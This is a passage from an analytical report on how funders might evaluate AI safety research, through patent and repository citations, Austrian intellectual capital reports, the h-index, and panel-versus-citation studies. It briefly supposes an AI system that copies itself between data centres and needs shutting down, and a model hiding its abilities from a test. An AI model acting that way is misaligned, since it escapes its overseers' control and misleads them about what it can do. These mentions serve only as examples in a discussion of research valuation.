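| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55.3%) |
| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52.2%) |
| All | 1,747 | 97 (5.6%) | 860 (49.2%) |

The 49% for repositories mostly shows how many teams released their code, because the typical paper with code had only one repository, probably the authors' own. The figure also partly reflects the addition of papers that were known to have code.

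Patents mostly cited papers that were also heavily cited in academic work. The 97 papers cited in patents averaged about 329 academic citations, compared with 33 for the rest. Age explains some of this difference, because older papers have had longer to collect both kinds of citation. Still, a funder that added patent citations to its academic citation counts would often reward the same papers twice.

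Septiandri and colleagues report that 16.9% of computer vision papers and 18.7% of language processing papers reached patents or repositories. They conclude that responsible AI research has lower rates, but the percentages for the other two fields combine both routes. The same calculation for responsible AI gives 97 + 860 − 63 = 894 papers, since 63 papers reached both. That is 51% of the total, about three times the rate in the other fields. The study's figures therefore do not support its conclusion, though responsible AI's apparent lead is also doubtful because of how the researchers selected papers.

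They also estimated how long patents take to cite a paper, using a method that allows for papers too new to have been cited yet. Suppose 100 papers are at least a year old and patents cite two of them in their first year, so 98% remain uncited. If only 50 of the uncited papers are old enough to follow for a second year, and patents cite two of those, 96% of that group remain uncited. The estimated share still uncited after two years is 0.98 × 0.96, or about 94%.

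By this method, papers took about a year to reach repositories. Most had not reached a patent by the end of the study, which covered eight years, so the time to reach patents is known only to be more than eight years. NSF's safety grants last three or four years, so patent citations would arrive far too late for a final evaluation.

Results for a single institution are also fragile. Cornell University ranked first for patents with just five papers. The University of Virginia, where the CRASH team works, had five papers linked to repositories and none cited in patents.

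Septiandri and colleagues acknowledge that their title matching may have missed some citations, that they used only US patents and GitHub, and that neither source captures influence on laws or society more broadly. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. No newer study seems to have tracked citations of safety papers in patents.

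### Patenting a safety method and citing a safety paper

A patent on a safety method is different evidence from a patent that cites a safety paper. OpenAI's application US2025348183A1 is an example of the first kind. It describes software that lets a model operate other programs on a user's computer. The software sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with an instruction such as where to click, and the software carries it out. A safety check first reads the model's description of its intended action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous. However, PatentVest worked mostly from patent descriptions, so OpenAI's legal claims may cover how the model operates programs more than the safety check.

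*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper that Septiandri and colleagues use as an example, explains why such systems become expensive to maintain. It is relevant to reliability, and at least one US patent cites it. But inventors and patent examiners cite earlier work to establish what was already known, so the patented invention may have little to do with reliability. A patent on choosing advertisements, for example, could cite the same paper. Septiandri and colleagues considered sorting citations by purpose but gave up because the available methods were too inaccurate.

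### Stars, forks, downloads and dependencies

Code repositories offer faster and more detailed records than patents. Four counts are common, and each records a different action.

| Count | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | GitHub users bookmarked the project | People can buy stars or add them from fake accounts |
| Forks | Users made their own copies of the code | Many users never change or run their copies |
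| Downloads | Computers fetched the software | Automated systems fetch it repeatedly |
| Dependencies | Other projects list the software as something they need | Abandoned projects still count, and private ones are invisible |

Download counts are the easiest to inflate by accident. Many programming teams automatically reinstall and test all their software whenever someone changes the code. A team that makes 50 changes a day could download a tool 10,000 times in 200 working days without the tool gaining any new users. Dependency counts are harder to inflate because another programmer has to build the tool into a project, but someone could still raise the number deliberately by creating empty projects that list the tool as a dependency.

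AISI's Inspect is a good test case for these measures. AISI released it as free, open-source software in May 2024 so that others could test language models with it. A user supplies a set of tasks, a "solver" that gives them to the model, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. The same test can run on models from different companies. The National Research Council uses the term "intermediate good" for publicly funded technology that others build on. Inspect is free, so usage counts are an obvious substitute for sales figures.

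Inspect's stars and downloads are public and change daily, so an evaluator has to record when she collected them. ETO's ORCA tool also compiles data on open-source software used in research. But she could not tell from these numbers who the important users are. If a leading AI company installed Inspect once to test its most powerful model, that would add one download, while a university course in which 100 students installed it for an exercise would add 100.

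Inspect can also run ordinary tests of mathematics or programming. A capability team might use it to decide which of two training methods produces the stronger model, and its downloads would look the same as a safety team's. Even a safety test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result, for example by delaying a release or strengthening a safeguard. If the test misses a dangerous ability, wide use could give many developers false confidence.

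Without Inspect, some of its users would probably have used the free tool for testing language models that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had already released. To find out what Inspect changed, an evaluator would have to ask a sample of users which tests they ran, whether they could have run them another way, and what they did differently because of the results.

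## Intellectual capital accounts: the theory and Austria's compulsory reports

Citations, patents and downloads measure what a project produced. Evaluators can also ask what the project did for the people who worked on it. *Scientific and technical human capital* (Bozeman, Dietz and Gaughan, 2001) proposed judging research programmes mainly by their effect on researchers' careers and lasting ability to contribute, and less by discrete products. By this standard, a safety grant that led to one minor paper could still be a success if it taught a doctoral student to find dangerous faults in AI systems and she kept doing so for thirty years.

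### What counts as capacity

Scientific and technical human capital is everything a researcher can draw on in her work. It includes the education and experience that economists usually call human capital, as well as tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully write down. An experienced tester at AISI, for example, may sense that a model is close to revealing dangerous information and know what to ask next. Bozeman and colleagues also include social capital, meaning the contacts who help a researcher choose problems and solve them.

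Bozeman and Mangematin (2004), in *Editor's Introduction*, found it surprising that scholars so rarely treated skills and networks as a single bundle. To test unreleased models for safety, a researcher needs both the contacts to get access and the skill to learn much from it. Adding separate scores for skill and contacts would hide this, because someone with 10 points for skill and none for contacts would get the same total as someone with 5 of each.

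*A churn model of scientific knowledge value* (Bozeman and Rogers, 2002) argues for evaluating capacity rather than output. In more than 30 case studies of government-funded research, Bozeman and Rogers found that many scientists saw the "project" as mainly a bureaucratic device and did not think of their work in terms of who paid for it. A list of what one grant produced may therefore reflect the bookkeeping more than the research. Results can also arrive very late. Bozeman and Rogers imagine a student on a failed project who learns a technique and, twenty years later, uses it to produce something that many other people adopt. An evaluator at the end of the grant would record only the failure. Since nobody who commissions an evaluation will wait twenty years, Bozeman and Rogers suggest assessing the ability to produce such results.

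One of their cases is a network of plant biologists. Programme managers at NASA and NSF picked ten unrelated proposals and added $5 million over five years to get the laboratories to work together. Most of the lead researchers had never met. After almost a year they agreed on a shared project about one small region of the root of *Arabidopsis*, a standard test plant in biology. They published in prominent journals, but they valued other results much more. The laboratories had agreed on standard experimental procedures, so they could finally combine their findings, and their students had worked directly with leading scientists, which they would normally have waited many more years to do.

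A count of papers would have missed both benefits. But the evidence comes largely from people who received the money, and Bozeman and Rogers had no comparison group of laboratories that worked separately. So although the case shows what capacity can look like, it doesn't show how much of it the extra $5 million bought.

### Value through use

Bozeman and Rogers also needed a way to value research without putting a price on it. In their account, a finding is only information until somebody uses it. Use turns it into knowledge and gives it value, which depends on how often people use it and for how many purposes.

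Suppose a university team publishes a test for whether an AI model is hiding some of its abilities. If nobody ever runs the test, it has no value. When an engineer at an AI company runs it on a new model, the test becomes knowledge and she becomes a better tester. She may then write an improved version that another team uses. Each use can therefore produce new information and more capable people. Bozeman and Rogers call this process "churn" because the word implies no particular direction.

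Bozeman and Rogers's main example is the Internet. Researchers developed e-mail almost as an aside, and the World Wide Web began as a tool for scientific collaboration. They argue that funders who followed the market signals of the time would have produced neither. Much of the knowledge moved with people. Vinton Cerf was a graduate student when work began on ARPANET, the government-funded network that preceded the Internet. He later helped design the Internet's main protocols, then developed commercial e-mail at the telecommunications company MCI. But the Internet is one of the most successful products of public research, so it can't show how often an investment in people pays off.

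The idea that unused information has no value also fits safety research poorly. A government might pay a laboratory to work out how to shut down an AI system that is copying itself between data centres, and then never need the procedure. Unless rehearsals count as use, Bozeman and Rogers would have to call the procedure worthless, although most people see value in a fire extinguisher they never use.

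*The expanded scientific and technical human capital model* (Corley, Bozeman and colleagues, 2019) later added a cultural dimension to the human and social ones. Culture could matter a good deal in AI safety. A researcher who moves from a university where everyone publishes to a government institute with confidential findings keeps her skills and contacts, but she may need new habits before she can make much use of them. If so, evaluators can't measure a person's capacity once and assume it stays the same in every workplace.

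### How Austria came to require reports

Bozeman and Rogers admit that their theory gives evaluators no precise numerical index. Austria has tried to supply numbers, using a method that grew out of 1990s management writing on how companies could account for their intellectual capital. The Austrian Research Centers, a research organisation now called the Austrian Institute of Technology, applied the idea to itself in 1999. Its report was the first intellectual capital report in German, according to *The Intellectual Capital Method* (Kivikas, Wiedenhofer and Friedl, 2014).

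The report followed a four-step model. Managers first set knowledge goals, ideally based on the organisation's strategy. They then described the human, structural and relational capital available to meet those goals. The third step covered the main activities that drew on this capital, independent research and contract research. The fourth recorded financial and non-financial results, including benefits to science and society. The German Aerospace Center and Austria's central bank later adopted the model.

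Austria's Universities Act of 2002 extended this kind of reporting to all the country's public universities. When the 22 universities became autonomous in 2004, the science ministry, which had approved even minor decisions, lost most of its direct oversight and much of its information. In *Digitizing the Austrian Universities’ ICR for an Effective Higher Education Governance*, Reisner describes the reports as one of the instruments parliament created to make up for this loss. He coordinates the reports at the ministry, so he knows the system well but is not an independent judge of it.

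*Intellectual capital reporting for universities*, a paper on the ministry's model, also justifies the choice of intellectual capital, arguing that a university's most valuable resources are its researchers and students, their relationships, and the organisation's routines. The legal duty to report began in 2005, according to *Intellectual capital reporting at universities* (Renzl, 2006), a study of a department in Innsbruck that had tried such reports for three years. The universities began issuing their reports in 2006.

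### What an Austrian report contains

Universities now report under a 2016 ordinance, which the ministry has since amended. The details below come from the ministry's guide to compiling the reports, BMBWF's *WBV-Arbeitsbehelf* (2024).

Each annual report consists of a written account of the university's activities, the indicators, and a section on the performance agreement. The university has to provide the written account in full only every third year. The performance agreement is a contract in which the university promises certain projects and goals in return for a three-year budget. The university marks each project green if it is going to plan, yellow if it is late or has changed, and red if it will not be finished within the period.

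University staff produce the indicators by counting, for example, everyone the university employs on 31 December. They send most figures to the ministry by 15 March, and ministry officials check whether they are plausible. The university's governing council then approves the whole report. Every indicator needs a written interpretation, and the ministry asks universities to explain why a number changed, not just that it rose or fell.

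There are 24 core indicators, and medical universities report four more.

| Part of the account | Core indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | 5 | Staff; newly appointed professors; pay gap between women and men |
| Structural capital | 2 | Income from research projects; investment in research infrastructure |
| Relational capital | 1 | Staff stays abroad |
| Core processes | 10 | Students who are taking exams; doctoral students employed by the university |
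| Output | 6 | Degrees; publications; patents, licences and spin-off companies |

Only eight of the 24 indicators in Austria's compulsory reports describe intellectual capital. Of the five under human capital, two cover staff and new professors. The other three cover equality between women and men, which is worth measuring but doesn't show what a university's researchers can do. The reports still include publications and patents, so Austria added intellectual capital alongside the usual measures.

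The staff indicator gives both the number of people and their full-time equivalent, and separates out researchers whose salaries come from external project money. A funder could use this to see how many research jobs depend on grants, but not what those researchers have learned.

For each new professor, the university reports whether the previous employer was the university itself or elsewhere in Austria, in Germany, in another EU country, in Switzerland or in any other country. The categories do not distinguish companies from universities, so a professor who came from Google DeepMind in London would be counted the same way as one who came from a London university.

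The two structural indicators are sums of money. Income from research projects is an especially odd measure of what stays when people leave. If a government gave a university €1 million for safety research, the indicator would rise by that amount over the life of the grant, even if the team left no tools, data or methods behind. An evaluator who counted the rise as an achievement of the grant would be counting the government's own payment.

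Relational capital has the fewest indicators of any category, with only one, for staff stays abroad. A week at a foreign university may lead to years of collaboration or to nothing. The written part of the report helps a little, because the ministry asks universities to name their strategic international partners, ideally 10 to 20.

### What the studies of the reports found

*The Suitability of Intellectual Capital Reports for the Quantitative Measurement* (Altenburger and Schaffhauser-Linzatti, 2015) examines whether the reports can be used to measure and compare universities' overall performance. It considers the requirements of several methods, including ordinary statistics, fuzzy logic and data envelopment analysis, and concludes that the reports do not provide adequate data for them. It recommends that Austria either adapt the reports to the methods' formal requirements or seriously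 discuss whether the reports are useful at all.

Data envelopment analysis compares what organisations produce with the resources they use, and scores each one against the best performers. Suppose laboratories A and B both have ten researchers. If A tests 20 models a year and B tests 10, B is 50% as efficient as A. But if the analyst also counts students, and A trains 5 while B trains 10, both score 100%, because the method lets each laboratory give the most weight to whatever it does best. With 22 universities, including art schools and medical schools, and dozens of possible measures, almost every university could be rated efficient.

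Fuzzy logic uses rules to combine judgements about vague categories, such as rating a university's staffing 70% "high" and 30% "medium". *Measuring intellectual capital in the university sector* (Veltri, Mastroleo and Schaffhauser-Linzatti, 2014) had applied this method to Austrian universities. Schaffhauser-Linzatti also worked on the 2015 study, so its negative verdict came from someone who had tried to measure these universities' intellectual capital herself.

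The verdict predates the current ordinance, but some of the difficulties remain. The BMBWF guide warns that job categories have changed, so readers can compare the 2024 staff figures with the previous year's only in total. It also warns that disciplines differ in how they publish and in how willing their researchers are to enter data, which makes universities with different specialities harder to compare. A funder of AI safety research would have the same trouble comparing a group that writes proofs with one that attacks chatbots.

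In *Ten years of using knowledge balance sheets in Austrian public universities*, Habersam, Piber and Skoog (2018) used documents and two series of interviews to study how people used the reports, looking for both useful and harmful effects. They traced many of the problems to the ministry's top-down introduction of the reports. They advised putting a "communicative culture" ahead of the measurement toolbox and discussing the numbers together with qualitative evidence of the work's value.

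Habersam, Piber and Skoog describe the effects more fully in a companion paper, *Calculative regimes in the making*, based on interviews in 2011/12 and 2016/17 with people in the universities and the wider higher education system. They found resistance and a good deal of "symbolic use", in which a university produces the figures to look well run to outsiders but makes its real decisions on other grounds. Resistance and symbolic use also had unplanned benefits, as people began to talk to each other in new ways and built networks across the system. In Bozeman and colleagues' terms, such networks are a form of capital, but the reports have no indicator for them.

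Although the reports' use inside universities is symbolic, Reisner lists several ways in which the ministry relies on them, including negotiating performance agreements, reporting to parliament and distributing some competitive funds. But he concedes that much of the information went unused. Officials had to search 22 separate documents by hand, and some of the ministry's experts did not know what the reports contained. The ministry has since introduced an online system for the written parts.

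None of these studies tested whether compulsory reporting made researchers more capable. That would be difficult in Austria because every public university had to report, leaving no similar universities without reports for comparison. The interviews are good evidence of how people reacted, but they cannot show what would have happened without the reports.

### Accounts for an invented safety laboratory

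Suppose a government sets up a laboratory with 20 researchers to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The government could borrow some indicators from Austria and write others to suit the laboratory's purpose. It would need to know whether each indicator describes what the laboratory can do (capacity), what the laboratory does with that capacity (use), or neither.

| Kind of capital | Indicator | What it measures |
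|---|---|---|
| Human | Researchers who can plan and run a full test unaided, as shown in a practical exercise | Capacity |
| Human | Months of staff time spent testing models | Use |
| Human | Pay gap between women and men | Neither |
| Structural | Tests that an outside engineer can run from the written instructions | Capacity |
| Structural | Models examined with those tests this year | Use |
| Structural | Money spent on computers | Neither |
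| Relational | Companies that have agreed to give access before release | Capacity |
| Relational | Safeguards that companies changed because of the laboratory's findings | Use |
| Relational | Staff stays abroad | Neither |

None of the Austrian-style indicators in the table measures either. Money spent on computers buys capacity only if the computers suit the work and somebody knows how to run them. A pay gap matters for fairness and might eventually drive good people away, but it doesn't measure their ability. Counting all 20 researchers would indicate capacity only roughly, since it would treat a beginner and an expert as equal. The practical exercise is better but more expensive, and a laboratory might instead use a panel's judgement or career records.

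Changed safeguards are the most informative line in the table because each one is also an outcome, but they are the hardest to count accurately. A company might have planned the change anyway, and might not tell the laboratory whether it had. The number could also fall for a good reason, if companies had begun to fix their models before sending them for testing.

The three categories also overlap. Suppose the laboratory has access agreements with four companies, two of which depend on the companies' trust in one senior researcher. If she leaves, the laboratory loses one person from its human capital and two of the four agreements from its relational capital. In the theory of Bozeman and colleagues, her contacts at those companies belonged to her all along.

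The theory and the Austrian practice treat a researcher's departure differently. An Austrian report covers one institution, so a researcher who leaves is a loss. Bozeman and colleagues follow the researcher's career, and if she moved to AISI and did equally useful work there, the public would have lost little or nothing. A government that used the laboratory's accounts to judge its grant could therefore punish the laboratory for training people whom other safety bodies wanted to hire.

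### Capacity without direction

The central objection to using capacity to judge a safety programme is that a laboratory could score well on every capacity indicator in the table and still do nothing for safety. A researcher who can uncover a model's hidden abilities knows how to get better performance out of a model, which companies that sell AI systems also want. A library of tests, such as Inspect, can also serve a capability team.

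Bozeman and Rogers accept that capacity can serve good or harmful ends. Under their "equality of use" principle, an evaluator records how widely and how often people use knowledge but stays neutral about what they use it for. If many people used a crackpot design for a perpetual motion machine and nobody used an article in a physics journal, only the design would count as knowledge. Harmful uses count too. Bozeman and Rogers write that their theory of value is "not a theory of the good", and point out that mathematics with origins in planning bombing routes now helps to direct ambulances.

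Such neutrality makes sense for a funder of general science, which cannot foresee most uses and may not want to choose between them, but not for a programme meant to bring about one kind of use. Suppose programme A trains ten people, of whom four go into safety research and six into capability work, while programme B trains six people who all go into safety. Programme A would score higher on capacity, by ten to six, even though B produced two more safety researchers.

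The true gap could be wider. If each capability researcher cancelled out half the benefit of one safety researcher, A's net contribution would be 4 − 3 = 1, against 6 for B. Nobody knows the real effect of capability work, which could be zero or even favour A, since some of it makes systems safer. A's six capability researchers might also have done the same work without the grant. But a capacity count would be ten in all these cases, so it can't help a funder choose between A and B.

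A funder can measure researchers' capacity separately from how they use it. Bozeman and Rogers say that a person can deplore a use of knowledge and still describe it impartially. A safety funder could let evaluators describe how people use their skills, then decide for itself which uses to pay for. For example, a team of ten capable researchers who spend 40% of their time on safety supplies four researcher-years of safety work annually.

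Capacity is still worth measuring on this approach, because a team of beginners might spend all its time on safety and find nothing. A government that discovers a dangerous model also has no time to train testers, so the ability to respond has some value even in years when nobody needs it. People doing capability work could in principle be part of this reserve, but only if they were willing and their employers let them.

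Some forms of capital are also easier to direct than others. An access agreement can limit a laboratory to using what it learns for safety testing, and test instructions can be shared only with approved users. No funder can put such limits on everything a person has learned, and most would not want to. A programme that is worried about how its capital will be used therefore has a reason to invest in structural and relational capital as well as in training.

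The reply holds only to the extent that a funder can see how people use their skills. Companies keep much of their work confidential, and someone with "safety" in their job title may mostly improve products. Some work, such as learning from human feedback, both advances safety and improves products. Goodhart's law applies here too, since rewarding programmes for trainees who take safety jobs would encourage people to apply the word "safety" more loosely.

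Early labels can be wrong even when everyone is honest. The Internet, whose history Bozeman and Rogers use to argue for capacity, came to be used in ways its builders did not expect. A method that looks like pure safety research this year could become a standard way to build stronger models, and the reverse could also happen. A funder would therefore have to check more than once what its former trainees were working on and how others were using the results.

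## Expert judgement and track records: measuring the quality of researchers

A funder that wants to support capable researchers has to identify them. Evaluators can't observe a researcher's quality directly, so they infer it from four main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Observation | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Publication record | Number of papers and citations | Other researchers find the work useful, and later work will be as good |
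| Prizes and previous employers | A committee or company once chose this person | The person is still good, and good at this kind of work |
| Competitive selection | Reviewers preferred one proposal to others | The project will achieve more than the rejected ones would have |
| A panel that reads the work | Experts gave the papers high scores | The papers are good, and their author will write more like them |

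### The h-index

The h-index is the best-known summary of a publication record. Evaluators calculate it for one researcher as Gnewuch and Ruas did for a group of papers. Suppose a researcher has six papers, with 50, 18, 7, 5, 4 and 1 citations. At least four papers have four or more citations, but fewer than five have five or more, so her h-index is 4.

A researcher with an h-index of 4 would still have an h-index of 4 if her top paper had 13,000 citations instead of 50. One famous paper can't distort the index as it distorts an average, but this also means the index doesn't reflect a real breakthrough. Someone with three papers cited 200 times each has an h-index of 3, while someone with ten papers cited 10 times each has an h-index of 10 with only a sixth as many citations.

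The h-index also favours older researchers, because it can rise but normally doesn't fall. *Auditing automated research assessment* (Gouveia, Silva and Amancio, 2026) describes a dispute about how this affects predictions of scientists' success. Acuna, Allesina and Kording reported in 2012 that a simple model explained 67% of the variation in neuroscientists' h-indices five years later. Penner and colleagues replied in 2013 that such results exaggerate how predictable success is. A scientist with an index of 30 today will have at least 30 in five years even if she never writes another paper.

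### Prizes, employers and competitions

Prizes and prestigious jobs reflect other people's judgements, and an evaluator often doesn't know the reasons for them. The National Research Council reported criticism of such indicators in Canada and Australia. These indicators can depend on where researchers live and what they choose to do, and an old award may be weak evidence of the quality of current work. Counting past research funding also rewards people who ask for more money to do the same work.

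A researcher's previous employer is particularly hard to interpret as evidence of quality in AI safety. If Google DeepMind hired a researcher, she probably impressed skilled people, but they may have wanted her to make models faster rather than to work on safety.

Winning a grant competition is weak evidence of a researcher's quality unless the evaluator knows who else applied, so a figure like the Alignment Project's selection rate does not measure quality by itself. Reviewers also disagree, and the National Research Council warned that, except for exceptionally good or bad proposals, the differences between reviewers may be larger than the differences between proposals. A researcher who narrowly won may have had generous reviewers.

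The Council suggested choosing at random among proposals near the cut-off and then following both the winners and the losers. Suppose a programme receives 100 proposals, of which 10 are clearly strong, 60 are clearly weak and 30 are close calls, with enough money for 10 of the 30. If the funder chose those 10 by lottery, the 20 losers would show roughly what the winners would have done without a grant. With so few people, a funder would need to combine several rounds before trusting the comparison.

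### How citation bias comes back

Evaluators look at the quality of researchers partly because they distrust citation counts. If they then measure that quality by past citations, they bring back any bias in those counts.

Safety papers average more citations than AI papers in general, so that bias need not be against safety. But citations do favour company researchers and methods that also improve products. A funder who selected people by h-index would tend to choose people who do such work. Their new papers would also be highly cited, which would look like proof that the funder had chosen well. Prizes, jobs and earlier grants can carry the same bias if the people awarding them looked at citations.

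A similar problem arose in an evaluation of the Pioneer Award, a US government prize for unusually innovative biomedical researchers. According to the National Research Council, Lal and colleagues found in 2012 that the winners performed as well as or better than most other groups of funded researchers on indicators including papers, citations and journal rankings. If the judges had chosen winners partly for their strong publication records, these results would show little more than that the winners had continued to publish well.

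Judging researchers by past citations is also unfair to newcomers, whom safety funders try to recruit from mathematics, economics and security. A mathematician may have fewer citations because her field cites less, and an economist may have spent years on one long paper. A security specialist who finds flaws for companies under confidentiality agreements may have an h-index of zero. Field-normalised citations would help the mathematician, but not a security specialist with no publications. None of these records shows how well someone's skills will transfer to AI safety.

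One alternative is a narrative CV, in which researchers describe their contributions in prose. FABBS's *Highlights from NASEM Workshop on Assessment and Incentives at U.S. Academic Institutions* lists it among the new methods speakers discussed at a National Academies workshop. The security specialist could explain what kind of flaw she found and name a client who can confirm it. But narrative CVs take longer to read and check, and they favour people who write well about themselves.

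### Do panels and citation counts agree?

If citation counts matched the judgements of expert panels, funders could save the cost of the panels. The best-known evidence on whether they match comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. In the 2014 REF, experts gave each submitted paper up to four stars, with four meaning "world-leading".

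*The Metric Tide*, a 2015 report, compared individual papers' ratings with their citations and found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means no linear relationship.) In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, Traag and Waltman (2018) objected that the REF exists to judge institutions, so the comparison should be between institutions. For each university and subject, they compared the share of papers rated four stars to the share that were among the most-cited 10% for their field and year.

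| Subject | Correlation between the two shares | Typical change in four-star papers if citations replaced the panel | Papers in the citation database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.89 | 27% | 78% |
| Physics | 0.86 | 12% | 95% |
| Clinical medicine | 0.86 | 15% | 95% |
| Computer science | 0.49 | 46% | 61% |
| Mathematics | 0.39 | 33% | 85% |

Agreement was poor in computer science and mathematics, two subjects that are important to AI safety. In computer science, this may be partly because the database lacked nearly two-fifths of the papers. Missing papers are a weaker explanation for mathematics, where coverage was better than in economics.

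The differences would affect university funding. Traag and Waltman estimate that each four-star paper brought a university about £10,000 a year in 2017–18. A computer science department with 20 such papers would have received about £200,000, so a 46% change would have added or removed £92,000.

Comparing totals instead of shares can make the agreement between four-star ratings and citations look much stronger. In mathematics, the correlation between a university's number of four-star papers and its number of highly cited papers was 0.96, but most of that figure reflects size, because large departments have more of both.

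### Why institutions agree better than single papers

Panel ratings and citation counts are both error-prone measures of an individual paper's quality. A reviewer may misunderstand an argument, and a mediocre paper may be widely cited because it appeared at the right time. When an evaluator averages over many papers, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the real differences between departments have a variance of 1, and each method's score for a paper has an independent error with a variance of 3. When scores are averaged over *n* papers per department, the correlation between the two methods is 1 / (1 + 3/*n*). It rises from 0.25 for single papers to about 0.57 for four papers and about 0.92 for 36, although neither method gets better at judging individual papers.

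A small safety grant may produce only a few papers, so averaging across them does little to reduce error. Averaging also removes only errors that differ from paper to paper. If citations understate the value of every security paper by half, the average for 100 of them will also be too low by half.

Reviewers also disagree with each other, so we can't expect citations to match a panel perfectly. Traag and Waltman had no scores from a second REF panel for the same papers, so they simulated them. In physics, citations agreed with the real panel about as well as a second panel might have.

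*Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2020) examines 4,560 papers from Italy's national research assessment, each read by two independent reviewers. The reviewers scored originality, methodological rigour and impact from 1 to 10, for a total between 3 and 30. The study tests how well the first reviewer's total matched the second's, and how well a formula based on citations could predict it.

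For single papers, the typical gap was about 3 points for both citations and a second reviewer. The gaps were generally smaller for universities' averages, and citations again did about as well as a second reviewer in most fields. Physics was the clearest exception, with a typical gap of 1 point for the second reviewer and 1.9 for citations.

The small typical gap is weaker support for citations than it seems, because if most papers have similar scores, a formula that predicted the average for every paper would also have a small gap. Two of the three authors also worked for the agency that runs the Italian assessment, which itself uses citation data.

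Agreement would not prove either method right. Traag and Waltman point out that reviewers may echo the citation counts they have seen, and that nobody has an independent measure of true quality to settle disagreements. None of these data concern AI safety, where databases may omit even more of the work than in computer science generally.

### Which criteria predict Brazilian awards?

Panels may also depart from their written rules. Brazil's national research council, CNPq, gives research productivity grants at levels ranging from 2 (the lowest) to 1A (the highest). Its regulations list many criteria, including publications, training students, recognition by other scientists, technology and patents. Gouveia and colleagues tested which of these criteria help predict a researcher's level.

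They combined official records of grants approved from 2002 to 2023 with CVs and citation data, and kept only computer scientists. They then trained several machine learning models to separate Level 1 researchers from Level 2 and, as a separate task, to pick out Level 1A from all the others.

To find out which criteria mattered, they grouped measures that rise and fall together, such as total citations and the h-index. They made a fake version of each group by shuffling its values among the researchers, which kept the numbers realistic but broke their link to the grant levels. They trained the models on the real and fake groups together, then measured how much worse the predictions became when they scrambled each group. They counted a real group as important only if, over many rounds, scrambling it worsened the predictions more than scrambling any fake group did, and did so much more often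 than chance would allow.

Given one random Level 1A researcher and one random researcher from a lower level, the best model ranked the 1A researcher higher about 97% of the time. For Level 1 against Level 2, the figure was about 91%. The criteria covering publications and citations, graduate supervision, and management positions passed in both tasks and in all four of the models used for this test. Those covering patents, registered software and other technology failed every time. Dropping the criteria that failed did not make the predictions noticeably worse.

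Seniority may explain part of the result. The supervision group included years since a researcher's doctorate, which alone predicted grant levels nearly as well as all the selected measures together. When Gouveia and colleagues plotted researchers by years since doctorate and h-index, the grant levels separated fairly clearly by years since doctorate but showed no clear pattern by h-index. A funder that copied these decisions could reward long careers, which few people in a young field have.

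Brazil's rules also take into account how much a computer scientist publishes outside computer science. This measure helped all four models separate Level 1 from Level 2, though the test does not show whether publishing more outside the field went with a higher or lower level. If a safety funder treated work in other fields as a weakness, it would penalise the economists and mathematicians it wanted to attract.

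The study does not prove that the panels ignored patents, because many researchers may have none or may leave them off their CVs. The models also couldn't use the free-text parts of the CVs, where researchers describe companies they founded and their effects on society. Because the data cover only people who won grants, they can't show what separates winners from rejected applicants.

Gouveia and colleagues suggest that much of the selection could be automated, but a model that reproduces past decisions also reproduces their mistakes. Earlier grants may also have funded some of the papers and students that predict a high level.

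### A dispute over private safety funders

Several private funders of AI safety rely heavily on their staff's judgement. In 2025, a critic wrote on an online forum that five major funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, chose grants informally, without written scoring rubrics. He had led an AI policy group that these funders turned down, and he complained that the rejections contained no scores and little explanation. His examples mostly concern policy and advocacy, so they are weaker evidence about how the funders judge technical research.

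The critic had helped run competitions for US homelessness services, where federal law required written scoring. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many homes as it had promised. He argued that written scoring makes funders decide what matters, helps applicants plan, and lets outsiders see when a decision doesn't match the funder's stated values.

His account is the main source for the funders' replies. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-functioning fund used formal criteria, and said their own fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another grantmaker thought good cost-effectiveness estimates were so difficult that qualitative best guesses were usually the only option. A third worried about Goodhart's law, because a group scored on its number of meetings with politicians could arrange hundreds of useless ones.

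Some funders document part of how they assess applications. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations, such as an applicant's track record and strategic judgement, but said it weighed them as a whole. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and compared the average with a threshold. They did not score each criterion separately, so two managers could both give an application +3 for unrelated reasons.

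The case for discretion is stronger in AI safety than in housing. Writing a rubric requires knowing in advance what good work looks like, and nobody can count prevented disasters the way an inspector counts homes. A rubric that awarded points for resembling earlier successes would favour established approaches over strange ideas that might turn out to matter. IBM's director of research told the National Research Council that the company relied more on judgement than on metrics for most of its research funding decisions.

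Yet discretion can disadvantage newcomers as much as an h-index does. A grantmaker who mainly trusts people she knows may overlook an unknown mathematician from another country, and nobody can detect that bias if she doesn't write down her reasons. Under the critic's proposal, a grantmaker could still use her discretion to overrule the points if she explained why. This seems a reasonable compromise, but neither side has offered evidence that its method selects better research.

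These are private organisations spending donors' money. Public assessments usually put more of the process in writing. The REF has a published star scale, Italy's assessment uses three stated criteria, and Brazil publishes its regulations and the names of grant holders. NSF's call for safety proposals stated what it would exclude and what would count as success. (Open Philanthropy helped to fund that programme, so some of its money also went through a public competition.)

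Panels still have discretion under written rules, and Brazil's seem to have rewarded a narrower set of achievements than the regulations list. But outsiders could discover this only because both the rules and the decisions were public. Public panels also withhold some information. The REF, for example, doesn't release its scores for individual papers.

### What a panel on finished safety projects would need

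The National Research Council considers peer review better suited to awarding grants than to judging how well a programme performed, though expert panels have sometimes judged performance too. A panel reviewing finished safety projects would need more than a list of publications. It could adapt Italy's system of two independent reviewers and scores from 1 to 10.

| Score | What reviewers would read | Question |
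|---|---|---|
| Originality | The main results and the closest earlier work | Did the team find or build something new? |
| Rigour | Papers, code, data and a record of failed attempts | Does the result hold up when a reviewer reruns part of the work? |
| Relevance to safety | The risk named in the proposal, and the results | Does the work address that risk, beyond making the system more capable? |
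| Use | Statements from users, confidential if necessary | Did anyone change a system or a decision because of it? |

The panel should report the four scores separately. A capability project might score 9 for originality, 9 for rigour, 1 for relevance and 8 for use, a total of 27. A safety project with 6 for each would total 24. A funder that looked at totals would prefer the first project, even though it did almost nothing for safety.

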